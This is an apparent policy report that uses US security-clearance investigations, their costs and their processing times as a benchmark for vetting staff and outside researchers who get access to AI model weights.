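# Security-clearance investigations as the upper limit of vetting for people with access to AI model weights

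## Why compare vetting for AI weights with a security clearance?

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, an investigator gathers records and interviews about the applicant, and an adjudicator uses them to make the decision. No state runs a deeper check on comparable numbers of people. AI developers now face a similar question of trust, because their most valuable asset is a computer file, and a person with permission to read it may be able to copy it and pass it on. Some of these people work for the developer, and others are researchers elsewhere who asked for a copy. Governments' decades of experience in deciding whom to trust with secrets is the best available guide to how much background checks could do for AI developers.

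### What a copy of the weights gives away

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, which training adjusts over months and at great expense until the model produces useful outputs. The finished numbers are called the model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs.

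Weights cost far more to make than to use. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Newer models have long overtaken both, but the gap between training and running costs still attracts thieves. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND's researchers thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

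Whoever holds the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can monitor customers' requests and block those it dislikes. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's lead author explains why these controls fail after a theft. The thief runs the model on separate machines, which the company can't monitor, and a little further training will remove any refusals the company trained into the model.

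Nobody can recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. Hosting sites can delete the file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier to casual users, but determined users will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix flaws in copies it does not control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote that openly released weights come with "no undo button", and they doubted that licences make up for this. Their example was the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

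No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was permanently leaked: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Neither company had guarded its weights closely, so the two cases are weak evidence of what a determined developer could prevent, but they do show that someone who already has the weights can leak them without a break-in.

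### Company staff and outside researchers

Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people at a leading AI company had access to that file, even at the companies that took security most seriously. Many of them needed it for their work. Engineers use the weights to build and run the models, and interpretability researchers use them to study how a model works internally. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether so many people should keep their access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

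They disagreed far less about the danger from insiders, and the issue has come up again since. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Former staff were unsurprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers were calling for tighter control over what employees can access.

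Outside researchers are people who do not work for the developer but ask for weights it withholds from the public. Giving them restricted access falls between an open release, which anyone may download, and a closed model, which customers can only query. Sharing weights this way lets scientists test a model, find its faults and adapt it to their own work.

Who receives the weights matters a great deal for models trained on biological data such as protein structures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Safety therefore depends mostly on external controls, including decisions about who gets the weights.

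In practice the decision rests on very little. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form is a good example. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules, and its weights are free for non-commercial research. An applicant supplies:

- a full name and country of residence
- an organisational email address and a Google account
- the name and country of a non-commercial organisation
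- a link to that organisation's website or, failing that, to something like a LinkedIn page that confirms it exists.

Google aims to reply to requests within two to three business days and may refuse anyone at its discretion. The form has no field for a criminal record, debts, foreign ties or referees. The terms forbid the recipient to share the weights outside the organisation, and each downloaded file carries an identifier tied to the request. The identifier could help Google trace a leak and may deter some people from leaking, but it gives Google no information about the applicant's character. Boston University requires each AlphaFold 3 user on its computing cluster to request a personal copy, so a single laboratory can have many copies, each obtained through the same short form.

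Other developers ask for less. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, lets a model's author require users to request access. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the site approves every request automatically once the user has shared contact details. An author who wants to review requests has to switch to manual approval. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, which describes the equivalent system for data, lists the minimum contact details as a username and an email address, and the author may add further questions.

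Neighbouring fields already have stronger vetting tools. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that these fields verify users through their institutions. No one has systematically applied such a system to AI and biosecurity.

### What a clearance permits

The American system has three levels of clearance, each defined by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes them as follows.

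| Level | Expected harm to national security from disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a label for material, much of it from intelligence work, that agencies keep in separate compartments. It is often mentioned alongside Top Secret, but it is not a fourth level. Someone with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to see the material in a compartment.

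To apply for a clearance, a person needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor them for a particular job. Getting the clearance does not let them browse classified information freely. Walsh and colleagues explain that a person gets access only if they are eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and they have a validated need to know the specific information.

In Executive Order 12968, the Clinton administration (1995) defined that last condition, need-to-know, as a determination by an authorised holder of information that the recipient requires it for a lawful government task. Need-to-know applies to particular facts, so it is narrower than the order's "need for access", which concerns a whole level of classification. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to see a file on satellites. Under section 1.2 of the order,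 in the text published by The American Presidency Project, no employee may have access without both eligibility and need-to-know.

AI security planning already draws on standards for protecting classified information. RAND's Security Levels, a scale for AI developers, run from SL1 to SL5, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material.

### Trusting people and limiting what they can do

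Need-to-know applies after investigators have judged a person, and it limits the damage if they were wrong, because it reduces the number of people who could leak any given secret. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo uses arithmetic to show how much that number matters.

Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98 percent sure that each of them would never steal the weights. If each person decides independently, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of at least one theft. The 98 percent is only an illustration, though Nevo doubted that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in so many people.

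A company can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access or by vetting them better. If only ten of the 50 keep their access, the chance of a theft falls to about 18 percent with no change in anyone's trustworthiness. To reach the same 18 percent with all 50, vetting would have to raise confidence in each person from 98 to 99.6 percent, which means cutting the individual risk fivefold, from one in 50 to one in 250. A company can shorten its access list in an afternoon, though its research may suffer. It is much less certain that any background check can reduce individual risk that much.

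Limits can also apply to what a trusted person does with the weights. Nevo suggested letting researchers run any code on a secure server while capping everything that leaves it, perhaps at 100 bits per second. At that rate a single terabyte would take about 2,500 years to extract, and RAND assumed that the largest models run to terabytes. The protection is weaker for specialised models, which can be far smaller. RAND's experts disagreed about this idea too. Some called output limits an extremely useful safeguard that would hinder legitimate work very little, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous for research.

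All of these limits depend on the weights staying on the developer's machines. Once an outside researcher has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer enforce them. Hugging Face lets model authors withdraw a user's access at any time, but this only blocks further downloads and doesn't remove the copy on the user's computer. Vetting can therefore be one of several safeguards for staff, but it is nearly the only one for outside researchers with a full copy, who are also the group that developers check least.

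One solution is to have researchers work where the file is kept. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends trusted research environments, which are controlled computer systems where approved scientists can work on hazardous biological data under continuous monitoring. The operators would check each user's credentials and block the export of raw weights from any model trained there on the most hazardous material. A scientist in such an environment is in much the same position as company staff, but gives up some of the freedom that makes a personal copy attractive.

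### The upper-limit argument

Clearance investigations are the strongest check that any state routinely applies, yet people who passed them, including Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, have leaked anyway. A developer that receives a request for weights will know far less about the applicant than the US government knew about either man, so it should expect leaks at least as often if it relies on its own, lighter check. On this argument, a clearance investigation is the upper limit of what vetting can achieve.

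Part of the argument is close to a matter of logic. An adjudicator who has the application form, the email address and a full background investigation should sort the same applicants at least as well as one who has only the form and the address, unless the extra information misleads. The argument sets a ceiling on vetting, not on security as a whole, because access limits can add protection that no investigation provides. We can't tell how high the ceiling is just from the fact that some cleared people leak, because a handful of leakers in a very large cleared workforce would be consistent with an excellent check.

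The argument for this comparison could fail in two places. The first is its premise that nothing stricter exists. Some agencies also require applicants to pass a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological examination. ClearanceJobs notes that the Department of Energy issues its own "L" and "Q" authorisations, and the most closely held military and intelligence work sits inside special access programmes. If such schemes catch people whom an ordinary clearance misses, the ordinary clearance is only the highest check in common use. The objection is weakened, however, because according to Government Technology no clearance ranks above Top Secret, and SCI limits access by adding controls on how information circulates. The polygraph and the examinations are the real exceptions, because they try to learn more about the person.

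The more serious difficulty is that people who hold weights may have different motives from people who hold secrets, and they face different penalties. The same person could therefore be safe with a state secret but careless with a model. A researcher may publish weights out of a belief in open software and see no harm in it, and outsiders have reason to offer very large bribes for a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Leaking classified information is a crime that can bring years in prison, whereas when Mistral's model appeared online, the chief executive publicly joked that the uploader might consider giving the company credit.

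Leaking model weights can be harder or easier than leaking classified documents, depending on where the weights are stored. A cleared official can memorise a secret or photograph a page, but no engineer can memorise terabytes of weights, so company staff behind good controls may find leaking harder than Snowden did. An outside researcher with a downloaded copy will find it easier, since the file is already on a machine that the developer does not control. A cleared insider can leak only the documents within reach, whereas one person with a full copy of the weights can leak the entire model, so a rate of leaks that a government can tolerate may be too high for a developer.

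## What does the government check before and after it grants a clearance?

A defence contractor that wants to hire an engineer for Top Secret work makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the application. The engineer then fills out a questionnaire and goes through a quick first screening, a background investigation and a decision, followed by automated checks for as long as they stay in the work, according to Walsh and colleagues. The investigation will almost certainly be done by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. It completed over 2.6 million in fiscal year 2025, including checks for jobs with no access to secrets, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

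### The questionnaire and the first screening

The engineer first fills out Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers about ten years of addresses, jobs and schooling, as well as relatives, foreign contacts and travel, arrests, drug use, debts and some mental health history. The engineer also names people who can confirm these details and signs releases that let investigators obtain records from employers, courts and banks.

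The government is replacing its current vetting form with a simpler one, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, as part of an overhaul of vetting that began in 2018. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), DCSA started collecting the new form in April 2026 from people who were updating their details, and received just over 300 in the first three months. The council plans to use the form for all vetting by September 2027.

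Completed questionnaires are worth stealing. In 2015 intruders compromised the Office of Personnel Management's systems, including vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractors, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An AI company that copied the government's questions would have to protect similar files on its own staff.

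After the applicant submits the form, the sponsoring agency reads it and searches credit, identity, citizenship, financial and law enforcement databases. Fingerprints let it search criminal records without relying on the name the applicant gave. If these checks find nothing worrying, some agencies issue an interim clearance and let the person start. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets clearance policy, and its *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* allow this only after the record checks most likely to reveal a problem.

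The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of workers going through vetting could start work before a final decision. Only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes jobs that need no clearance, so the share among Top Secret applicants may be quite different. An employer that lets people start early accepts some risk from people it has only partly checked. That risk could matter a good deal for AI weights, because one day of access may be enough to copy them.

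### What Tier 5 adds to Tier 3

The engineer's case now goes to an investigator, who checks the form against records and arranges interviews. The depth of the investigation depends on the job, and the government has long sorted investigations into five tiers. In *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide from the jobs site ClearedJobs.Net, Jones matches Tier 3 to Secret and Confidential clearances and Tier 5 to Top Secret.

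| | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Criminal, credit and federal files | The same, plus court records such as bankruptcies and divorces, and checks on a spouse or partner |
| Interview with the applicant | Only if something needs explaining | Always |
| Interviews with other people | Only if something needs explaining | References, neighbours, employers and colleagues |

In the interview, the investigator goes through the questionnaire with the engineer and asks about gaps and contradictions, such as a former employer remembering a dismissal where the engineer wrote "resigned". The investigator then asks people who know the engineer about the engineer's honesty, drinking, money, foreign ties and loyalty. The engineer named some of these people, but a good investigator also looks for others, because applicants choose referees who like them.

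Tier 5 therefore mostly adds interviews. A company can buy a criminal record search and a credit report for any employee who consents, but it would find it harder to send a trained interviewer to the person's neighbours and former colleagues. Clearance-level vetting would have to include those interviews.

Tier 5 also supports the Department of Energy's "Q" authorisation and most special access programmes, which use the same background investigation and add other controls. The government is reducing the five tiers to three, with Secret work in a "Moderate" tier and Top Secret work in a "High" tier. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others have until September 2027.

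### How an adjudicator decides

The findings then go to an adjudicator. Every agency uses the same criteria, set out in ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). Its 13 guidelines appear below, with typical examples of what raises concern.

| Guideline | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism |
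| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, property or business abroad that expose the person to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Acts that favour another country over the United States |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal conduct, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, concealment or rule-breaking |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that leads to poor judgement, such as drunk driving |
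| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use or misuse of prescription drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, even without a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate breaches of security rules |
| L. Outside activities | Work that conflicts with security duties |
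| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access to computer systems, or misuse of them |

Guidelines K and M would carry over to AI weights almost unchanged. The first three concern loyalty to a country, so a company would have to decide what loyalty it wanted instead. None of the 13 guidelines is aimed at a person who simply believes that information should be free. That belief would count mainly after the person had acted on it, for instance by leaking something. This matters because a researcher who releases weights on principle may have no debts, criminal record or foreign handler.

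SEAD 4 calls for the adjudicator to make a "whole-person" judgement, a common-sense decision that weighs favourable and unfavourable information from the applicant's past and present. Suppose two applicants each owe $30,000. One fell into debt after surgery, told the investigator and has kept to a repayment plan for three years. The other ran up the debt gambling last winter and left it off the form. Guideline F applies to both, but the second is far more likely to be denied a clearance.

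SEAD 4 gives nine factors for weighing conduct like this:

- how serious and extensive it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what was happening
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- whether the person took part voluntarily
- signs of rehabilitation or lasting change
- the motive
- the scope for pressure or coercion
- the likelihood that it will happen again.

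If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security. One serious problem or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal. The adjudicator can also grant a clearance with a warning, or as a formal exception when the agency can manage a specific risk. The directive forbids adjudicators to draw a negative inference solely because someone has had mental health counselling. It treats lying on the form as a significant concern in its own right, because the process depends on people telling the truth about themselves.

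Walsh and colleagues note that each agency judges risk against its own mission, so one may accept a history that another rejects. A refused applicant can contest the decision under Part 5 of Executive Order 12968, which provides for a written explanation, access to the documents behind the decision so far as national security permits, a lawyer at the applicant's own expense, and an appeal to a high-level panel. SEAD 4 treats those procedures as the minimum but does not itself create a right that a court would enforce.

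### How many people the government refuses

Nobody publishes a good current refusal rate for Top Secret applicants, and the best agency figures are more than ten years old. C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015) reported that, among the agencies it named, the highest refusal rates for new applicants were 9.2 percent at the National Security Agency, 7.4 percent at the National Reconnaissance Office and 3.9 percent at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Agencies revoked existing clearances less often. Only the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, at 2.2 percent, and the National Reconnaissance Office, at 1.6 percent, revoked more than 1 percent.

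Public reporting of denial rates then stopped. According to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, ODNI named seven agencies in its reports through fiscal 2015, replaced the names with numbers for the next two years, and dropped the section in 2018. The government presumably still has the figures, because a federal statute, as published by FindLaw, calls for yearly counts of decisions that end in denial or revocation.

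The same guide gives a much lower number, 0.22 percent, based on about 1,744 final letters of denial or revocation. According to the guide, this should not be read as an applicant refusal rate. The letters went to both new applicants and people losing an existing clearance, and the total used to calculate the percentage also includes decisions on general suitability for employment, identity credentials and alerts about people already at work. A first-time applicant should therefore expect a refusal rate well above 0.22 percent.

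Even a reliable refusal rate would measure only part of the investigation's effect. Some people never apply because they know what an investigator would find, and others withdraw or lose the job offer before an adjudicator rules. A low rate could mean that vetting deters unsuitable applicants, or that it fails to detect them.

### Continuous vetting

For decades, people who received a clearance could expect little further checking until their next scheduled review. Agencies repeated the investigation every ten years for a Secret clearance and every five for Top Secret (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). Backlogs stretched the Top Secret interval to six years for a time, according to Jones. Someone who went bankrupt or joined an extremist group a year after a review might keep a clearance for years if nobody reported it.

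Continuous vetting replaces that cycle with repeated computer searches. According to Walsh and colleagues, these searches cover criminal and terrorism files, credit reports, public records, foreign travel, signs of suspicious money transfers, and information specific to the person's agency.

Continuous evaluation, an earlier form of continuous vetting, ran the same kind of data searches alongside the scheduled reviews. *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* adds that continuous vetting also draws on agencies' own checks, such as monitoring what staff do on work computers. The number and type of checks depend on the risk of the job.

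A new record that matches a person triggers an alert. The record might show an arrest, a large cash transaction or a trip abroad that the person did not report. *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting* gives the example of debts totalling more than $20,000 that have gone unpaid for over 120 days. Such an alert can help the employee, who may not know about the debt or may need financial counselling before a creditor or foreign intelligence officer exploits it.

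An alert does not remove a clearance by itself; people decide what to do with it. DCSA (2022) described four stages. First, a database match produces the alert. DCSA staff then assess whether it is valid and worth pursuing, since it may concern someone else with the same name. Next, investigators gather facts, and finally an adjudicator decides whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance. ODNI's management standards make the person's agency responsible for evaluating alerts and require immediate action on an imminent and serious threat. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* explains that a suspension is temporary and that the person can seek a hearing only after a final adverse decision.

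DCSA was continuously vetting about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal 2025. GAO reported that year that, according to the reform council, everyone in a national security position was enrolled. By the June quarter of 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the entire vetted workforce, but only 54 percent of staff in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but don't require access to classified information.

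Under ODNI's standards, agencies are to stop continuous vetting when someone no longer works for the government or on its behalf. A former official may remember secrets but loses access to the files. An outside researcher who had downloaded model weights could keep the whole model after the project, the job and the monitoring had ended, so continuous vetting would need to last for as long as the researcher had the copy.

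### What the alerts have caught

The number of alerts has grown faster than the government's ability to handle them. Czyz told Congress that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Jones, who measured the bars on a government chart, found that they peaked at about 125,000 in the following quarter and then fell to roughly 50,000. The council gives no reason for the drop.

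Jones also cites a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or about 4.5 a year if that rate held. An alert counts as actionable if it contains information that is new to officials and needs their review, even if the person has done nothing wrong.

In an older count, DCSA (2021) reported 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000 (43 percent) were actionable. The automated checks therefore found much that people had not disclosed, but in most of the remaining cases the employee or somebody else had already reported the matter.

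The government's quarterly reports give the number of alerts but not the number of clearances lost because of them. The 1,744 final letters give only a rough sense of scale because they cover new applicants as well as existing holders. There are tens of thousands of new alerts every quarter, so the great majority must end without a final revocation, though some people may resign or move to other work first.

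Serious alerts can also wait in a queue before DCSA investigates them further. The number waiting rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the June quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported contractors' complaints that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new posts. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. The delay hurts innocent employees and also gives anyone who is a threat more time to do harm.

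People also don't always lose their jobs when a security concern is known. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) covered an inspector general's report on staff at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Homeland Security officials denied that these employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting. Whoever is right about those cases, better detection of security concerns does little good unless someone acts on them.

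Continuous vetting finds some problems much sooner than periodic reviews would. In DCSA's 2021 figures, issues were found on average seven years and one month before the next review was due for Secret holders, and two years and seven months before it for Top Secret holders. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a case in which the system found a warrant for attempted murder, over an incident the previous day, when the suspect's next review was five and a half years away. In another case, an alert three days after a person's enrolment showed that a different agency was already investigating that person over possible terrorism, including plans to target US facilities.

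Those gains may be overstated, because DCSA measured the time to the next scheduled review, not the time until someone would otherwise have found out. Police might well have contacted the employer of a man wanted for attempted murder long before five years had passed. The terrorism case is better evidence for the system, because one part of the government held information that another part needed.

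### The end of scheduled reinvestigations

DCSA retired the periodic reinvestigation at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) had already ended it for cleared contractors and told them to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* also directs agencies to stop periodic reinvestigations. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the June quarter of 2026. The government still uses reinvestigations for serious problems that continuous vetting finds, until new investigation types are ready.

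Jones points out that Executive Order 12968 still requires reinvestigations, but the government treats enrolment in an approved continuous vetting programme as meeting that requirement. For Top Secret holders, the old review brought an investigator back to talk to the employee and people around them. Now those conversations happen only if an event or an update prompts them. Continuous vetting helps the government learn more quickly about things that leave records, but it removes some regular chances to hear about anything else.

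Continuous vetting is also unfinished. The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because improvements to continuous vetting have been late. The council expects to move the national security workforce to its fullest version in fiscal 2028. Meanwhile, the system runs on old computers, and a third of the agencies that GAO surveyed in 2025 said delays in replacing them had disrupted their continuous vetting.

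### Artificial intelligence in casework

DCSA has begun to use AI to handle the volume. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using it to "make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". An investigation involves many small decisions, such as whether two records refer to the same person or whether a date on a form conflicts with a payroll file.

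In its strategic plan, DCSA (2026) promises that people will "own every trust decision". It also aims to make virtual interviews the default and to have at least ten AI pilots in regular use by March 2027. A separate service, eVetting, already automates adjudication in simpler cases and had 39 agency users by the June quarter. The amount of human judgement that remains will therefore depend on which cases officials classify as simple.

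The plan's measures of success for the AI pilots are cost and speed, so waiting times may well fall. It has no target for catching more of the applicants who are dangerous. If a program reads files faster, investigators could use the time they save for more interviews, which would make the check more thorough, or the agency could close cases sooner.

### What record checks cannot see

A database search works when an institution has recorded a person's conduct and shares its records. Courts record arrests, lenders record missed payments and border officers record journeys. A change of political belief creates no such record, and neither does resentment after a missed promotion. Allegiance is the hardest case. SEAD 4 states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators."

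Vetting covers only part of what an employee says online. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists a separate directive, SEAD 5, on collecting social media information for vetting, but it covers only publicly available material. Investigators may find a post under a real name, but they will probably miss a message in a private chat group or under a pseudonym that nobody has linked to the employee. Monitoring of work computers can catch a strange search or a bulk download, but not what an employee does on a personal phone at home.

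The government relies on cleared staff to fill these gaps. Another directive, SEAD 3, requires them to report certain matters about themselves, such as foreign contacts, and worrying conduct by others. Reporting works best when the employee is honest or a colleague is alert, so it works badly when someone hides a grievance well or when coworkers hesitate to ruin a friend's career over a casual remark.

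AI developers would face the same limits and have fewer records to search. Private employers can buy credit and criminal checks, but they lack the government's access to terrorism files and border records. They have one advantage, which is that engineers handle weights on the company's own systems, where unusual copying may be easier to detect than a change in an engineer's intentions.

### Checks beyond a clearance

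Several intelligence agencies supplement the standard investigation with a polygraph examination, in which an examiner records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while asking questions. The narrower version covers spying, sabotage and unauthorised disclosure, and the fuller version also covers crimes, drug use and lies on the questionnaire. Scientists dispute the polygraph's accuracy, and SEAD 4 bars agencies from acting against someone based on the examiner's reading of the charts alone. The examination can still lead people to admit things that no record search would have found.

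The three agencies with the highest refusal rates in 2015 all do intelligence work, where polygraphs are common. The extra checks may turn up more problems, but these agencies may also set stricter standards or attract different applicants, so we can't tell from the refusal rates alone whether the extra checks are the reason.

The nuclear weapons programme adds further checks. The Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712) for people with access to nuclear explosives or the most dangerous nuclear materials. They must already hold a Q authorisation, which is based on a Tier 5 investigation. Every year they also undergo a supervisor's review, a security file review and a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation, and managers then decide whether to recertify them. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. A supervisor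 with a safety or security concern can take someone off the work immediately while others investigate. The Defense Department applies a similar Personnel Reliability Program to military staff who work with nuclear weapons.

A clearance adjudicator judges whether a person can be trusted with secrets, and a reliability programme also checks whether that person is currently fit to do a dangerous job. A psychologist who talks to the employee every year and a supervisor who has a duty to notice changes could spot a breakdown or a growing grievance that isn't recorded in any database. An employee who stays calm and hides a firm intention to leak could still pass.

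A clearance is therefore the strictest vetting that the United States applies to millions of people, but stricter vetting is in use. Only a few hundred employees can access a leading company's weights, so a reliability programme could give them closer, personal attention. Outside researchers would be much harder to include, because the developer does not employ their supervisors and may never meet them.

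## What do clearance investigations cost, and how long do they take?

A US agency pays $5,890 for a Top Secret clearance investigation and $455 for a Secret one. The applicant pays nothing but may wait eight months for an answer. The wait can cost an employer far more than the investigation. The wait is also harder to measure, because officials publish several different figures for it and miscalculated some of them for years.

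### What DCSA charges

DCSA sets its prices in advance. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, DCSA (2025) held them at the previous year's level, subject to final approval by the Defense Department. Agencies outside that department pay these rates:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Tier 5 investigation (Top Secret) | $5,890 |
| Tier 5 investigation, priority service | $6,361 |
| Tier 3 investigation (Secret) | $455 |
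| Continuous vetting | $6.95 a month per person |

Defense agencies pay $6,240 for a Tier 5 (Top Secret) case and $735 for a Tier 3 (Secret) case, including adjudication, the decision on whether to grant the clearance. The difference between these prices and those for the investigation alone suggests that adjudication costs between $280 and $350. That is a small part of the Top Secret price but more than a third of the Secret price.

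A Tier 3 case can cost much more than $455. DCSA adds $1,056 if an investigator has to interview the applicant to clear up something in the file, and another $990 for checks abroad. A case that needs both costs the agency $2,501.

Interviews also account for most of the price difference between Tier 3 and Tier 5. An agency can buy some checks individually from DCSA, including an FBI fingerprint check for $10, a credit check for $12 and a search of FBI investigation files for $24. An interview with one person who knows the applicant costs $424, and a full interview with the applicant costs $1,139. At those rates, interviewing the applicant and ten other people would cost $5,379, nearly the price of a Tier 5 investigation. A company that bought only the record checks would save most of that money.

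Continuous vetting costs less than periodic reinvestigation for Top Secret holders, but more for Secret holders. Five years of continuous vetting cost $417, against $3,230 for the Tier 5 reinvestigation that Top Secret holders used to undergo every five years. For Secret holders, ten years of continuous vetting cost $834, about twice the $410 price of the old ten-yearly reinvestigation, but the checks are far more frequent.

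DCSA has also set prices for agencies that want to adopt the new three-tier system early. A High investigation costs $6,000, close to the Tier 5 price. A Moderate investigation costs $845, nearly double the Tier 3 price, because DCSA has spread the cost of extra interviews and foreign checks across every case.

### Who pays, and why prices are rising

The government pays for every investigation, through either the Defense Department or the agency that sponsors the clearance. Government Executive's *Dropping the Price Point for Doing Background Investigations May Help Improve Vetting* (2022) explains that individuals cannot buy their own. A contractor pays for its own security office and for the wages of new employees waiting for a decision.

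Those wages can be the largest cost. Suppose a contractor hires an engineer on $120,000 a year who can do no useful work without a Top Secret clearance. If the clearance takes 243 days, the latest average for contractors' employees, the contractor would spend about $80,000 on salary before the engineer could start work, more than 13 times the price of the investigation. Most employers would avoid some of that by finding the engineer other work or delaying the start date, but they would still lack the engineer for the job they were hiring for.

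DCSA pays for its work from a working capital fund, an account that takes in customers' payments and uses them to cover running costs. OpenOMB's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Working Capital* shows that the fund expected to collect about $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026. When a fund like this charges too much, it builds up cash. DCSA (2023) announced a one-time cut of 18 percent for fiscal 2024 to return the surplus to customers. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* gives the standard prices over ten years:

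| Fiscal year | Tier 5 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | $5,596 | $433 |
| 2021 | $5,465 | $425 |
| 2022 and 2023 | $5,410 | $420 |
| 2024 | $4,435 | $345 |
| 2025 | $5,355 | $415 |
| 2026 and 2027 | $5,890 | $455 |

The 10 percent rise in fiscal 2026 was the first step in a plan to make prices cover the full cost of each service. *For Administrators*, a National Institutes of Health page for staff, reproduces DCSA's explanation that it had held or lowered its rates for six years to run down its cash reserves. DCSA told customers to expect a similar rise in fiscal 2027 but dropped it after finding savings in an internal review. A Tier 5 investigation now costs only about 5 percent more than in 2018, so its price has fallen after adjusting for inflation.

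### How long a clearance takes

In early 2026 the Performance Accountability Council announced that DCSA was completing Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days and Secret ones in 44. Both had last been nearly that fast in 2012. A contractor who planned around the 57 days would have badly underestimated the wait, because the figure covered only the investigation, left out the slowest tenth of cases, and described the pace "by the end of the quarter". The council's next report put the average for the full quarter at 90 days, or 108 with the slowest cases included.

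Congress introduced the "fastest 90 percent" measure in 2004. Officials remove the slowest tenth of cases and average the rest. This stops a few extreme cases from distorting the figure, but it also hides how long people with complicated histories wait. The council began reporting on all cases in the June quarter of 2026.

End-to-end processing covers a longer period. According to the council's supplement, the clock starts when an agency begins collecting information from the applicant and stops when it records the adjudicator's decision. For high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, the process took 205 days in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and 148 in the second. The target is 75 days. The latest figures for each measure are:

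| What the figure covers | Days | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk investigation only | 67 | Fastest 90 percent, June quarter of 2026 |
| High-risk investigation only | 82 | All cases, June quarter of 2026 |
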